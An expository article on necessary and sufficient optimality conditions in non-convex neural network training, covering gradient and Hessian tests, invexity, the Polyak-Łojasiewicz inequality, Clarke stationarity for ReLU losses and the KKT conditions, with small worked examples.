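# Necessary and sufficient optimality conditions in non-convex training

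## What training minimises and what an optimality condition says

An optimality condition is a test that helps find or confirm the lowest point of a function. The simplest one, taught in calculus courses, is that the slope is zero at the bottom of a smooth valley. Training a neural network is also a search for a low point, over millions or billions of numbers, and the same test applies. But the slope is also zero on hilltops, on level ledges and at the bottom of every shallower valley, so a zero slope doesn't prove that a point is the lowest.

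### The loss and the way down

A model, in this setting, is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. The smallest interesting case has one parameter, w, and predicts w·x for an input x. Suppose the data consist of two examples: input 1 with correct output 2, and input 2 with correct output 4. Square the gap between prediction and correct output on each example, average the two squares, and the result is

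F(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)².

This number is the loss. It is 10 at w = 0 and zero at w = 2, where the model gets both examples right.

Larger cases have the same form. Sun (2020), in *Optimization for deep learning*, writes training as the minimisation of

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)),

where the sum runs over n examples, θ stands for all the parameters together, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output on example i, yᵢ is the correct output, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch. For quantities the penalty is usually the squared gap. For yes-or-no questions, with y equal to +1 or −1, a popular choice is log(1 + exp(−y·z)), where z is the model's output. Language models use cross-entropy: the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact came next.

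The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way, again and again:

new θ = old θ − η × (gradient at old θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In the example, the gradient is 5(w − 2). If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, w moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, while the loss falls from 10 to 2.5, 0.625 and 0.156. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

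*Nothing from Something* (2026) documents a modest run that trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 98,000 steps, using a refined version of this rule and 480 passages of 1,024 tokens per step. The final training loss was 2.99. The lowest possible loss is zero for the toy model but unknown for this language model, so we can't tell from the 2.99 how far above the minimum the run stopped.

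### Stationary points, minima and convexity

With a single parameter the loss is a curve, and nearly all the vocabulary fits on it. Take

f(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x².

The heights can be negative, since only comparisons between them matter. The slope is 12x(x + 1)(x − 2), which is zero at x = −1, 0 and 2. A point where the gradient is zero is a stationary point. At x = 2 the height is −32, the lowest value on the curve, so this is the global minimum. At x = −1 the height is −5. No nearby point is lower, so this is a local minimum, but it is 27 higher than the global minimum, which makes it a bad local minimum. At x = 0 the curve falls on both sides, so this is a local maximum.

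A curve can also level off and then carry on in the same direction. The curve x³ has zero slope at x = 0, but it is lower to the left and higher to the right. A saddle point is a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The name makes more sense with two parameters. Moving away from the origin, x² − y² rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis, so its graph is shaped like a saddle.

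A function can also have more than one global minimum, or none. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, works through x⁴ − 2x², which has global minima at x = −1 and x = 1, both with value −1. Farina (2024), in *First-order optimality conditions*, uses x³ + 3x² − 6x − 8 as a puzzle for students. It has a local minimum near x = 0.73, with value about −10.4, but no global minimum, because the function decreases without bound as x goes to −∞. At x = −10 its value is −648.

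A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The function x² is convex. For example, the line joining its points at x = −1 and x = 3, whose heights are 1 and 9, has height 5 at x = 1, where the curve has height 1. The function x⁴ − 2x² is not convex, because the line joining its two minima is level at −1 while the curve rises to 0 between them.

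In a convex problem every local minimum is global. Lee proves this by supposing that x is a local minimum and that f has a lower value at some distant point y. By convexity, the value of f a fraction t of the way from x to y is at most (1 − t)·f(x) + t·f(y), which is less than f(x) however small t is. There are therefore lower points arbitrarily close to x, which contradicts the assumption that x is a local minimum. A zero gradient is enough to show that a point is a global minimum, because a convex function never falls below its tangent, and the tangent is level where the gradient is zero. Course notes from Stanford therefore advise that for a convex function one need check only the gradient. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex.

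### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Every number divisible by 4 is even. Divisibility by 4 is therefore sufficient for being even, and being even is necessary for divisibility by 4. Being even is not sufficient for divisibility by 4, since 6 is even but not divisible by 4.

The gradient of a smooth, unconstrained loss must be zero at every local minimum, but a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum. If the slope at some point is 3, a step of 0.01 to the left lowers the loss by about 0.03, so the point is not a minimum. Farina describes the solutions of "gradient equals zero" as a list of candidates that may contain false positives but never leaves out a true minimum. For example, −x² and x³ both have zero slope at x = 0, but neither has a minimum anywhere.

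A list of candidates is still useful. For 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x², the zero-derivative test leaves only −1, 0 and 2. The function grows without bound in both directions, so it has a minimum, which must be at one of these points. Its values there are −5, 0 and −32, so the minimum is at x = 2. This argument requires a necessary condition, a reason to believe that a minimum exists, and a list short enough to check. For a neural network, nobody can write out the list, and training finds only one entry on it or a point near one.

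A sufficient condition guarantees that any point meeting it is a minimum. For example, a point with zero slope and upward curvature is a local minimum. With many parameters, the curvature comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. But a minimum can fail a sufficient condition. The curve x⁴ has its global minimum at 0, where the curvature is zero. A point that fails a sufficient test may therefore still be a minimum, while passing a necessary test only keeps a point as a candidate.

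Every minimum satisfies the necessary condition, but a point can satisfy it without being a minimum, just as 6 is even but not divisible by 4. People easily assume otherwise, probably because the minimisation problems they meet early, such as fitting a straight line by least squares, are convex, and in those problems every point that satisfies the condition is a minimum.

When the parameters must also obey constraints, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace the zero-gradient condition. When the unknown is a function rather than a list of numbers, the Euler-Lagrange equation replaces it. Under suitable assumptions, every minimum satisfies these conditions, but in non-convex problems, points and functions that are not minima can satisfy them too.

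### From a stationary point to a useful model

Four claims about the end point of a training run are easy to confuse: that the point is stationary, that it is a local minimum, that it is a global minimum of the training loss, and that the model there is useful. For a smooth loss without constraints, every global minimum is a local minimum and every local minimum is stationary, but the converses do not hold in general.

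**A stationary point need not be a local minimum.** Suppose we run gradient descent on x³ from x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope is 3 at the start, 0.03 at x = 0.1 and 0.0003 at x = 0.01, so the steps keep shrinking and x approaches 0 without passing it, even though x³ is lower for every negative x. The gradient alone doesn't distinguish this point from a minimum. The classical convergence theorems guarantee only stationarity. In Sun's version, if the change in the gradient is never more than β times the change in the parameters, and the learning rate is a constant below 2/β, then every point the run settles on is stationary. Sun adds that for neural networks no single β works everywhere, so even this guarantee needs extra assumptions.

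Large training runs may not reach a stationary point. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the length of the gradient during training. It shrank, as expected in theory, for good optimisers on the small image dataset CIFAR-10 and on the language model BERT. On GPT-2 it hardly fell even though the optimiser kept making progress, and on the large image dataset ImageNet it rose.

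**A local minimum need not be global.** On the earlier curve, 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x², gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches different minima from different starting points. From x = −1.5 it moves to −1.185, −1.101, −1.060 and so on, and settles at −1, where the height is −5. From x = 0.5 it settles at 2, where the height is −32.

**A global minimum of the training loss need not be a useful model.** "Useful" is a vague word, but its measurable part is accuracy on inputs outside the training data. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the goal of optimisation is to reduce error on the training data, whereas the goal of learning is low error on all other data.

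Consider a model that predicts a·x + b·x², and two training examples, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The squared-error loss is ½(a + b − 1)², so any pair with a + b = 1 fits the data perfectly. One such model has a = 1 and b = 0, and another has a = 0 and b = 1. For the input 3, the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 9, and other pairs that fit perfectly can predict any number. If the true rule is "output equals input", the first model is perfect and the second is badly wrong. The loss is convex, so every stationary point is a global minimum, but a global minimum of the training loss can still predict badly on new inputs.

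The small model's ability to fit anything is evidently not due to its size, because real networks can do the same. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the true labels of training images with random ones and found that standard networks still reached zero training error, with test error no better than chance.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, then made the two-model comparison with correct labels. They trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 from an ordinary random start, and it correctly classified 100% of the training images and 84.8% of the test images. They trained another copy on randomly labelled versions of the images before switching to the true labels. This copy also reached 100% on the training images, but 56.0% on the test images. Strictly, the two are tied on the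 number of training mistakes, since both made zero, the lowest number possible.

The 29-point difference comes from a deliberately bad start, training on random labels, which nobody does in practice. Differences between ordinary runs look smaller. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained with batches of 32 and 2,048 examples all reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by 2.25 points.

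Models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks, varying the optimiser but keeping the starting weights and data order fixed. On held-out data, the size of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7%, but their forecasts differed from one another by 5 to 17% of the typical error. Such differences can matter a good deal in individual cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that equally accurate medical models may rate the same patient as low, medium or high risk.

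Under some conditions, most global minima generalise well. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) considered a learner that picks uniformly at random among all the parameter settings of a large ReLU network that fit the training data. They proved that if a small network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true rule, the random pick errs on a new input with probability of at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where W and D are the width and depth of the large network and n is the number of examples. The bound holds because the large network can imitate the small one in so many ways that these good settings take up more volume than the bad ones. The large network has roughly W²·D parameters, so when w·d is much smaller than W, the bound can be informative even with fewer examples than parameters. However, it assumes that the data follow a rule such a small network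 can reproduce, which checking the training loss can't confirm.

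## Gradient and curvature tests for an unconstrained loss

At a local minimum of a smooth loss L, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Both facts follow from applying one-variable calculus to the loss along a straight line, φ(t) = L(θ + t·d), where θ is a point and d is a direction. Because the parameters are unconstrained, t may be positive or negative.

### The tests and their proofs

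If θ is a local minimum of the loss L, then for every direction d the function φ(t) = L(θ + td) has a local minimum at t = 0, so φ′(0) = 0. By the chain rule, φ′(0) is the dot product ∇L(θ)·d. Lee takes d to be the gradient ∇L(θ) itself, which makes the dot product the squared length of the gradient, so the gradient must be zero.

With the slope gone, the next term decides how φ behaves near t = 0:

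φ(t) ≈ φ(0) + ½t²·(dᵀHd),

where H is the Hessian, dᵀHd is the curvature of the loss in the direction d, and the error is much smaller than t². If dᵀHd were negative for some d, a small step along d would lower the loss, and θ would not be a minimum. So the curvature is zero or positive in every direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, and the curvature along any other direction is a weighted average of them. Checking every direction therefore reduces to checking that no eigenvalue is negative.

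The sufficient condition is slightly stronger, requiring a zero gradient and a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive. If the smallest eigenvalue is m, a step of length r in any direction raises the loss by at least ½mr², minus an error that shrinks faster than r². For small enough r, the error is smaller than ½mr², so the point is a strict local minimum.

This proof uses derivatives at a single point, so it can't rule out a lower point far away. On the curve 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² from the previous section, the bad local minimum at x = −1 has curvature 36 and passes the sufficient test.

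A critical point satisfies the necessary second-order condition but not the sufficient one when its Hessian has some zero eigenvalues and no negative ones. Lee compares x₁⁴ + x₂² and x₁³ + x₂². At the origin, both have zero gradient and Hessian eigenvalues 0 and 2. The origin is the global minimum of x₁⁴ + x₂², but x₁³ + x₂² decreases as x₁ moves from 0 to negative values with x₂ = 0. Because the two functions have the same gradient and Hessian at the origin, no test that uses only these can distinguish them.

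Higher derivatives settle this pair, but not every case. The function that equals e^(−1/x²) for x > 0, −e^(−1/x²) for x < 0, and 0 at x = 0 has all its derivatives equal to zero at 0, but 0 is not a minimum.

### A model with two weights

The smallest model that shows all this in a neural network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·b·x. It is a network with one hidden layer, one unit in that layer, and no activation function. Give it a single training example, x = 1 with correct output 1. The loss is

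L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The gradient is (ab − 1)·(b, a), so the only stationary points are the origin and the points where ab = 1.

The Hessian of the loss ½(ab − 1)² has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the others are −1, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The loss there is ½. Moving to a = b = 0.1 lowers it to 0.490, and moving to a = 0.1, b = −0.1 raises it to 0.510. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and the second-order test correctly rules it out as a minimum.

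The loss is zero on the curve ab = 1, and a squared error can't be negative, so every point on the curve is a global minimum. But the sufficient test fails at all of these points, because it requires every Hessian eigenvalue to be positive and the eigenvalues there are 0 and a² + b². At (1, 1) they are 0 and 2, and at (2, ½) they are 0 and 4.25. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, in which a grows, b shrinks, and the product stays the same.

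It is hard to see how the sufficient test could have done better. Along a continuous set of minima the gradient stays at zero, so its rate of change in that direction, which is what the Hessian measures, is zero too. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, trace such sets to models with more parameters than data, to redundant parameterisations and to symmetries. The two-weight model has all three: doubling a and halving b changes nothing about the function it computes. What identified these points as global minima was knowing in advance that the loss can't go below zero. (Weight decay, the penalty on the squared weights, breaks the tie between them, and a later section works that out.)

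### A third weight

Adding a layer makes the output a·b·c·x and the loss ½(abc − 1)². The gradient, (abc − 1)·(bc, ac, ab), is zero at the origin. The Hessian is also zero there, because every entry contains a factor that vanishes at the origin. The origin therefore passes both necessary tests, zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalue.

The origin is not a minimum. Along the line a = b = c = t, the loss is ½(t³ − 1)² = ½ − t³ + ½t⁶. At t = 0.1 this is 0.4990, below its value of ½ at the origin, and at t = −0.1 it is 0.5010. Near the origin the loss changes by about −t³, which a test that uses only first and second derivatives can't detect.

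The other stationary points with loss ½ have exactly one nonzero weight, and there the second-order test does work:

| Model | Stationary points | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights | a = b = 0 | ½ | 1, −1 | saddle point |
| Two weights | ab = 1 | 0 | 0, a² + b² | global minima |
| Three weights | a = b = c = 0 | ½ | 0, 0, 0 | saddle point |
| Three weights | only a nonzero | ½ | 0, a, −a | saddle points |
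| Three weights | abc = 1 | 0 | 0, 0, (bc)² + (ac)² + (ab)² | global minima |

The change from two weights to three is an instance of a general theorem about linear networks (networks without activation functions) trained on squared error. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that, under mild conditions on the data, the Hessian of a network with one hidden layer has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle point. With two or more hidden layers, it has no negative eigenvalue at some saddle points. Every local minimum is global in both cases, but for the deeper networks the two necessary conditions alone aren't enough to prove this, because some saddle points also satisfy them.

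Flat saddle points also slow training. When gradient descent starts with every weight at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the two-weight model takes 19 steps to bring its weights above 0.5, and the three-weight model takes more than 80. The three-weight model is slower because its gradient near the origin shrinks with the square of the weights rather than in proportion to them. Methods that escape saddle points by finding a direction of negative curvature also fail at the three-weight model's origin, because no such direction exists there.

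### Losses for which a zero gradient is enough

Under what conditions on the loss does a zero gradient prove a global minimum? Convexity is the familiar one. The previous section relied on the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent, and the proof is short. By convexity, for any two points θ and θ′ and any t between 0 and 1,

L(θ + t(θ′ − θ)) ≤ (1 − t)·L(θ) + t·L(θ′).

Subtract L(θ) from both sides and divide by t. The left side is then the average slope over a short step from θ towards θ′, and the right side is L(θ′) − L(θ). As t shrinks to zero, the left side becomes ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ). So

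L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ),

and if the gradient at θ is zero, no θ′ has a lower loss.

The two-weight loss isn't convex. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have loss 0, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has loss 0.158. The loss isn't convex even in a small region around a minimum, for a reason Liu, Zhu and Belkin give in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, and no piece of a curved set of minimisers has this property, however small. They conclude that convexity is the wrong tool for models with more parameters than data, even locally.

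**Invex functions.** A weaker property than convexity is enough. A differentiable function L is invex if for every pair θ, θ′ there is some vector η(θ, θ′) with

L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·η(θ, θ′).

A differentiable loss L is invex if there is a vector function η(θ′, θ) such that L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀη(θ′, θ) for all θ and θ′. Convex functions satisfy this with η = θ′ − θ. Every stationary point of an invex function is a global minimum, because a zero gradient removes the last term. Conversely, if every stationary point of L is a global minimum, L is invex. Where the gradient is zero, the inequality holds with η = 0 because θ is a global minimum. Elsewhere, it holds with equality when η is the gradient multiplied by (L(θ′) − L(θ))/‖∇L(θ)‖². *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) credits this equivalence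 to Craven and Glover.

Invex functions are exactly the functions for which the gradient test is sufficient. The definition is of limited use as a tool because it mostly restates this property, and finding η can be as hard as checking the stationary points directly. Direct checking is sometimes easy, as in Karimi and colleagues' example x² + 3sin²x, which is not convex because its curvature at x = π/2 is −4. Its slope is 2x + 3sin(2x). For positive x, the slope could be zero only where sin(2x) is negative, which first happens beyond x = π/2. There, 2x is greater than 3, so 3sin(2x) can't cancel it. The same argument works for negative x, so the only stationary point is the global minimum at 0.

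Training stops at a small gradient, though, and hardly ever at a gradient of exactly zero. An invex function can have a tiny gradient at a point with a high loss. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, give the example

(x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)².

The function f(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + (x²y − x − 1)² is never negative, and its only stationary points, (−1, 0) and (1, 2), both have value 0. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, so f is invex. Even so, a small gradient does not guarantee a value near the minimum. At x = 0.01, y = 10,100, the gradient has length 0.04 but f is 0.9998. As x shrinks toward 0 with y = (1 + x)/x², the gradient goes to zero while f approaches 1.

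**The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality.** A condition that Polyak published in 1963 excludes this. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality holds if there is some μ > 0 such that, at every θ,

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ·(L(θ) − L\*),

where L\* is the lowest value of the loss. At a stationary point the left side is zero, so L(θ) = L\* and the point is a global minimum. Every function that satisfies the inequality is therefore invex. It also turns a small gradient into a bound on the loss: if μ = 1 and the gradient has length 0.01, the loss is within 0.00005 of the lowest possible.

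The inequality also gives a rate of convergence. Suppose, as in Sun's theorem earlier, that the gradient never changes by more than β times the change in the parameters. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 1/β then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β). By the PL inequality, each step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/β of the excess loss L − L\*. The proof does not use convexity.

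The guaranteed rate can be much slower than the actual rate. For x² + 3sin²x, Karimi and colleagues give μ = 1/32, and β is 8, so each step is guaranteed to remove only 1/256 of the excess, and eight steps about 3%. Starting from x = 3, eight steps actually reduce the function from 9.06 to 0.001.

Convexity and the PL inequality can hold together, but neither implies the other. The function x⁴ is convex but violates the PL inequality, because half its squared slope is 8x⁶, which near zero is smaller than any fixed positive multiple of x⁴. Gradient descent on x⁴ still converges to the minimum, but more and more slowly.

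In the two-weight model, the squared length of the gradient is (ab − 1)²(a² + b²). Half of that is

½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)·L.

The lowest loss is zero, so the PL inequality holds with constant μ wherever a² + b² ≥ μ, which is outside a disc of radius √μ around the saddle point at the origin. If the disc is small, the inequality fails inside it. At the origin, the left side is 0 and the right side is μ/2.

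No smooth loss whose minimisers form the curve ab = 1 can satisfy the PL inequality on the whole plane. Boumal and colleagues proved that if a smooth function satisfies the inequality everywhere, its minimisers form a connected set. The curve ab = 1 has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

Near each point of the curve, the PL inequality does hold. Rebjock and Boumal showed that, for twice continuously differentiable functions, the inequality holds near a minimum exactly when the minima there form a smooth set and the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. The two-weight model meets this condition at every global minimum, since the nonzero eigenvalue a² + b² is at least 2 on the curve. The sufficient test therefore extends to sets of minima, as long as the curvature is zero only along the set.

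The identity for ½‖∇L‖² extends to any model trained on squared error, and Liu, Zhu and Belkin build their analysis on it. With one training example, the factor in front of L is the squared length of the gradient of the model's output, which is a² + b² here. With n examples, the factor is replaced by an n × n matrix called the tangent kernel, whose entries are the dot products between the examples' output gradients. Its smallest eigenvalue is used as μ. By counting parameters against equations, they expect the kernel of a model with more parameters than data to be singular only on a small set, and only at isolated points when there is a single example.

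That count is a heuristic, and the three-weight model departs from it. The factor there, (bc)² + (ac)² + (ab)², is zero whenever two of the weights are zero, so the inequality fails along three lines. These lines are still a tiny part of the full space of weights. The same paper proves that, for sufficiently wide networks, the inequality holds near the random starting point, which bears on whether training reaches a global minimum. The inequality can't hold everywhere for typical deep networks because, as Karimi and colleagues note, they have stationary points that aren't optimal.

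### Losses without a minimum

These tests all apply to a candidate point, but some losses have no minimum. The function e^(−w) is positive for every w and approaches zero as w grows. Its infimum, the greatest number that it never goes below, is therefore 0, but it has no minimum. Its slope, −e^(−w), is never zero, so it has no stationary points either.

The logistic penalty from the previous section, a common training loss, behaves the same way. For a model w·x and one example, x = 1 with label +1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.313 at w = 1 and 0.000045 at w = 10. It is convex, smooth and bounded below, but it has no minimum. Gradient descent keeps increasing w for as long as it runs, and the study of classifiers trained to perfect accuracy starts from this behavior.

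Squared error can have the same defect. *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (2022) proves this for networks with softplus activation, log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU, when the target function is ReLU itself. The network (1/c)·log(1 + e^(cx)) gets closer to ReLU as c grows. The largest gap between them, at x = 0, is 0.69 for c = 1 and 0.0069 for c = 100. But a softplus network with finite weights is smooth, and ReLU has a kink, so the error never reaches zero. The result applies to the average error over a continuous range of inputs, so the network might still fit every example in a finite training set exactly.

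If a loss does not attain its infimum, the weights must grow without bound along any run whose loss approaches the infimum. The PL inequality rules out such losses. Boumal and colleagues proved that a smooth function satisfying it everywhere attains its minimum. The function e^(−w) violates the inequality at large w because its squared slope, e^(−2w), shrinks faster than the function.

### Kinks

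The proofs above assume a smooth loss. ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and the loss of a ReLU network has similar kinks. The gradient doesn't exist at a kink, but a minimum can occur there. For example, |x| has its minimum at 0, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1, and it has no point with zero slope.

Where the loss is not differentiable, the usual replacement for the zero-gradient condition is due to the mathematician Francis Clarke. The Clarke subdifferential at θ is the set of all limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching θ, together with all weighted averages of those limits. The point θ is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero. For |x| at 0, the limits are −1 and 1, and their weighted averages fill the interval from −1 to 1, which contains zero. Where the loss is smooth, the set contains only the gradient,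 so the condition again requires the gradient to be zero.

Every local minimum is Clarke stationary, as Li, So and Ma (2020) explain in *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization*, so the condition is necessary. It also accepts many points that are not local minima. At 0, the function −|x| has the same Clarke set as |x|, the interval from −1 to 1, so 0 is Clarke stationary even though it is the global maximum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the smooth test likewise accepts the maximum of −x², so they give an example that the smooth test rejects and the Clarke test accepts. Their function equals x + x²sin(1/x) for positive x and x otherwise. Its slope at 0 is 1, so the smooth test rejects that point. But close to 0, its slope keeps swinging between about 0 and about 2 for positive x, so the Clarke set at 0 is the interval from 0 to 2, which contains 0, and the point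 counts as stationary.

False candidates also occur in a ReLU network with one weight w and one example, x = 1 with correct output 1. Its loss, ½(max(w, 0) − 1)², is flat at ½ for negative w and has slope −1 just to the right of zero. The Clarke set at w = 0 is the interval from −1 to 0, so the point is Clarke stationary, but moving to w = 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405.

A sharper test requires the slope to be nonnegative in every direction. At 0, |x| passes this test, while −|x| and the one-weight network fail it. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (2018) adds a curvature condition for the directions in which the slope is zero, which gives ReLU networks a counterpart of the second-order necessary test. The directional test is hard to compute for large networks, and Tian and So (2023) proved in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*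 that even an approximate version is intractable in general.

Even computing the Clarke set takes care, because the ordinary rules of differentiation can fail at kinks. The function max(x, 0) + min(x, 0) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But the sum of the Clarke sets of its two parts at 0 is the interval from 0 to 2, which contains zero. Software that differentiates each part separately and sets its slope at the kink to 0 computes a slope of 0 there for the whole function.

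Tian and So also describe a problem with deciding when to stop. Earlier work had shown that every point a standard version of SGD adapted to losses with kinks settles on is Clarke stationary, but the gradient may never become small along the way. On |x|, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 goes from 0.25 to 0.15 to 0.05, then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. The slope has size 1 at every step, so a rule that waits for a small gradient would never end the run, even after x is within 0.05 of the minimum.

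## The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for constrained problems

The gradient test assumes you can step away from a minimum in any direction. Constraints rule out some of those steps. Lee's smallest example is to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The best allowed point is x = 1, where the slope is −2 rather than zero. Moving right would lower the loss, but the constraint forbids it.

Such limits also occur in training. *Position* (2025), which argues for explicit constraints in deep learning, cites limits on the number of nonzero weights, fairness requirements across 100 sub-groups, and safety thresholds for language models.

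### Forces at a boundary

A ball rolling down the curve (x − 2)² from the left comes to rest against a wall at x = 1, where the slope pushes it to the right with force 2 and the wall pushes back with equal force. The wall can only push, and it exerts no force on a ball that isn't touching it. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions extend this balance and these rules to any number of parameters and constraints, with each constraint acting as a wall.

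The general problem is to minimise f(x) subject to inequalities gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and equalities hⱼ(x) = 0. A point is feasible if it satisfies all of them, and an inequality is active at a feasible point if gᵢ(x) = 0 there, so that the point touches the wall. The gradient ∇gᵢ points towards the forbidden side, so the wall's push is −λᵢ∇gᵢ for some number λᵢ ≥ 0, the multiplier. An equality acts as a wall on both sides, so its multiplier νⱼ can have either sign. The Lagrangian collects everything in one function:

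L(x, λ, ν) = f(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x) + Σ νⱼhⱼ(x).

A feasible point x\* is a KKT point if there are multipliers for which these four conditions hold:

- **Stationarity:** the gradient of L with respect to x is zero at x\*, so the forces balance.
- **Feasibility:** gᵢ(x\*) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x\*) = 0.
- **Non-negative multipliers:** λᵢ ≥ 0, because walls only push.
- **Complementary slackness:** λᵢgᵢ(x\*) = 0, so a wall that the point doesn't touch exerts no force.

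A local minimum satisfies the KKT conditions if the constraints are well behaved, but it can violate them otherwise. Suppose all the constraints are inequalities gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, and let d be a direction with ∇gᵢ·d ≤ 0 for each active constraint. If the constraints are well behaved, x can move along d, at least to first order, and stay feasible. At a local minimum such a move can't lower f, so ∇f·d ≥ 0. Because this holds for every such d, Farkas's lemma, a result in linear algebra, implies that −∇f is a sum of the active ∇gᵢ with non-negative weights, which are the multipliers.

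For a small problem, one can solve the conditions by guessing which constraints are active. Lee minimises ½(x₁ − 2)² + ½(x₂ − 1)² subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. If the constraint is inactive, its multiplier is zero and stationarity gives (2, 1), which violates the constraint. The constraint must therefore be active, so x₁ + x₂ = 2. Stationarity gives x₁ = 2 − λ and x₂ = 1 − λ, so λ = ½ and the solution is (1.5, 0.5). With 20 inequalities there are more than a million possible sets of active constraints, so practical solvers use more efficient searches.

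The multiplier λᵢ also measures how sensitive the best achievable value of f is to the constraint. If gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 is loosened to gᵢ(x) ≤ u for a small u > 0, that value falls by about λᵢu. In the wall example, λ = 2, so moving the wall from 1 to 1.01 should lower the best value by about 0.02. It actually falls from 1 to 0.9801.

William Karush derived these conditions in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago in 1939. Cottle (2012) recounts in *William Karush and the KKT Theorem* that the thesis went unpublished and that Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker found the conditions independently and published them in 1951. Kuhn learned of the thesis in 1974 and wrote to Karush the next year that he intended to set the record straight. Karush replied that as a struggling graduate student he had never thought of publishing the thesis.

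### KKT points that are not minima

Minimise −x² on the interval from −1 to 2. The constraints are −1 − x ≤ 0 and x − 2 ≤ 0, with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, and stationarity reads

−2x − λ₁ + λ₂ = 0.

| KKT point | Multipliers | Value of −x² | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 0 | 0 | global maximum |
| x = −1 | λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 0 | −1 | bad local minimum |
| x = 2 | λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 4 | −4 | global minimum |

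All three points satisfy the KKT conditions, so the conditions don't distinguish x = 2 from the other two. The larger multiplier at x = 2 only means that moving that end of the interval would change the objective value more.

As on the quartic curve earlier, the starting point determines where gradient descent ends. If we move x back to the nearest endpoint whenever it leaves the interval, a run from −0.5 ends at −1, a run from 0.5 ends at 2, and a run from 0 never moves.

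The KKT conditions matter in practice for training networks. Under suitable assumptions, classifiers trained to perfect accuracy approach KKT points of a constrained problem that maximises the margin between classes, and some optimisers have fixed points that are KKT points of a problem that limits the size of the weights.

### Minima that are not KKT points

The problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 has only one feasible point, x = 0, which is therefore the global minimum. The gradient of x is 1 and the gradient of x² at 0 is 0, so stationarity requires 1 + λ·0 = 0, which no λ satisfies.

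Minimizing x subject to x² ≤ u gives x = −√u, with multiplier 1/(2√u), which is 5 for u = 0.01 and 50 for u = 0.0001. The multiplier grows without limit as u approaches 0, and at u = 0 no multiplier exists. *Radial Epiderivative Based Fritz John and KKT Conditions in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed sequential conditions that need no assumption on the constraints. Roughly, these require only a sequence of points and multipliers that comes ever closer to satisfying the KKT conditions, as the points and multipliers above do when u shrinks to 0.

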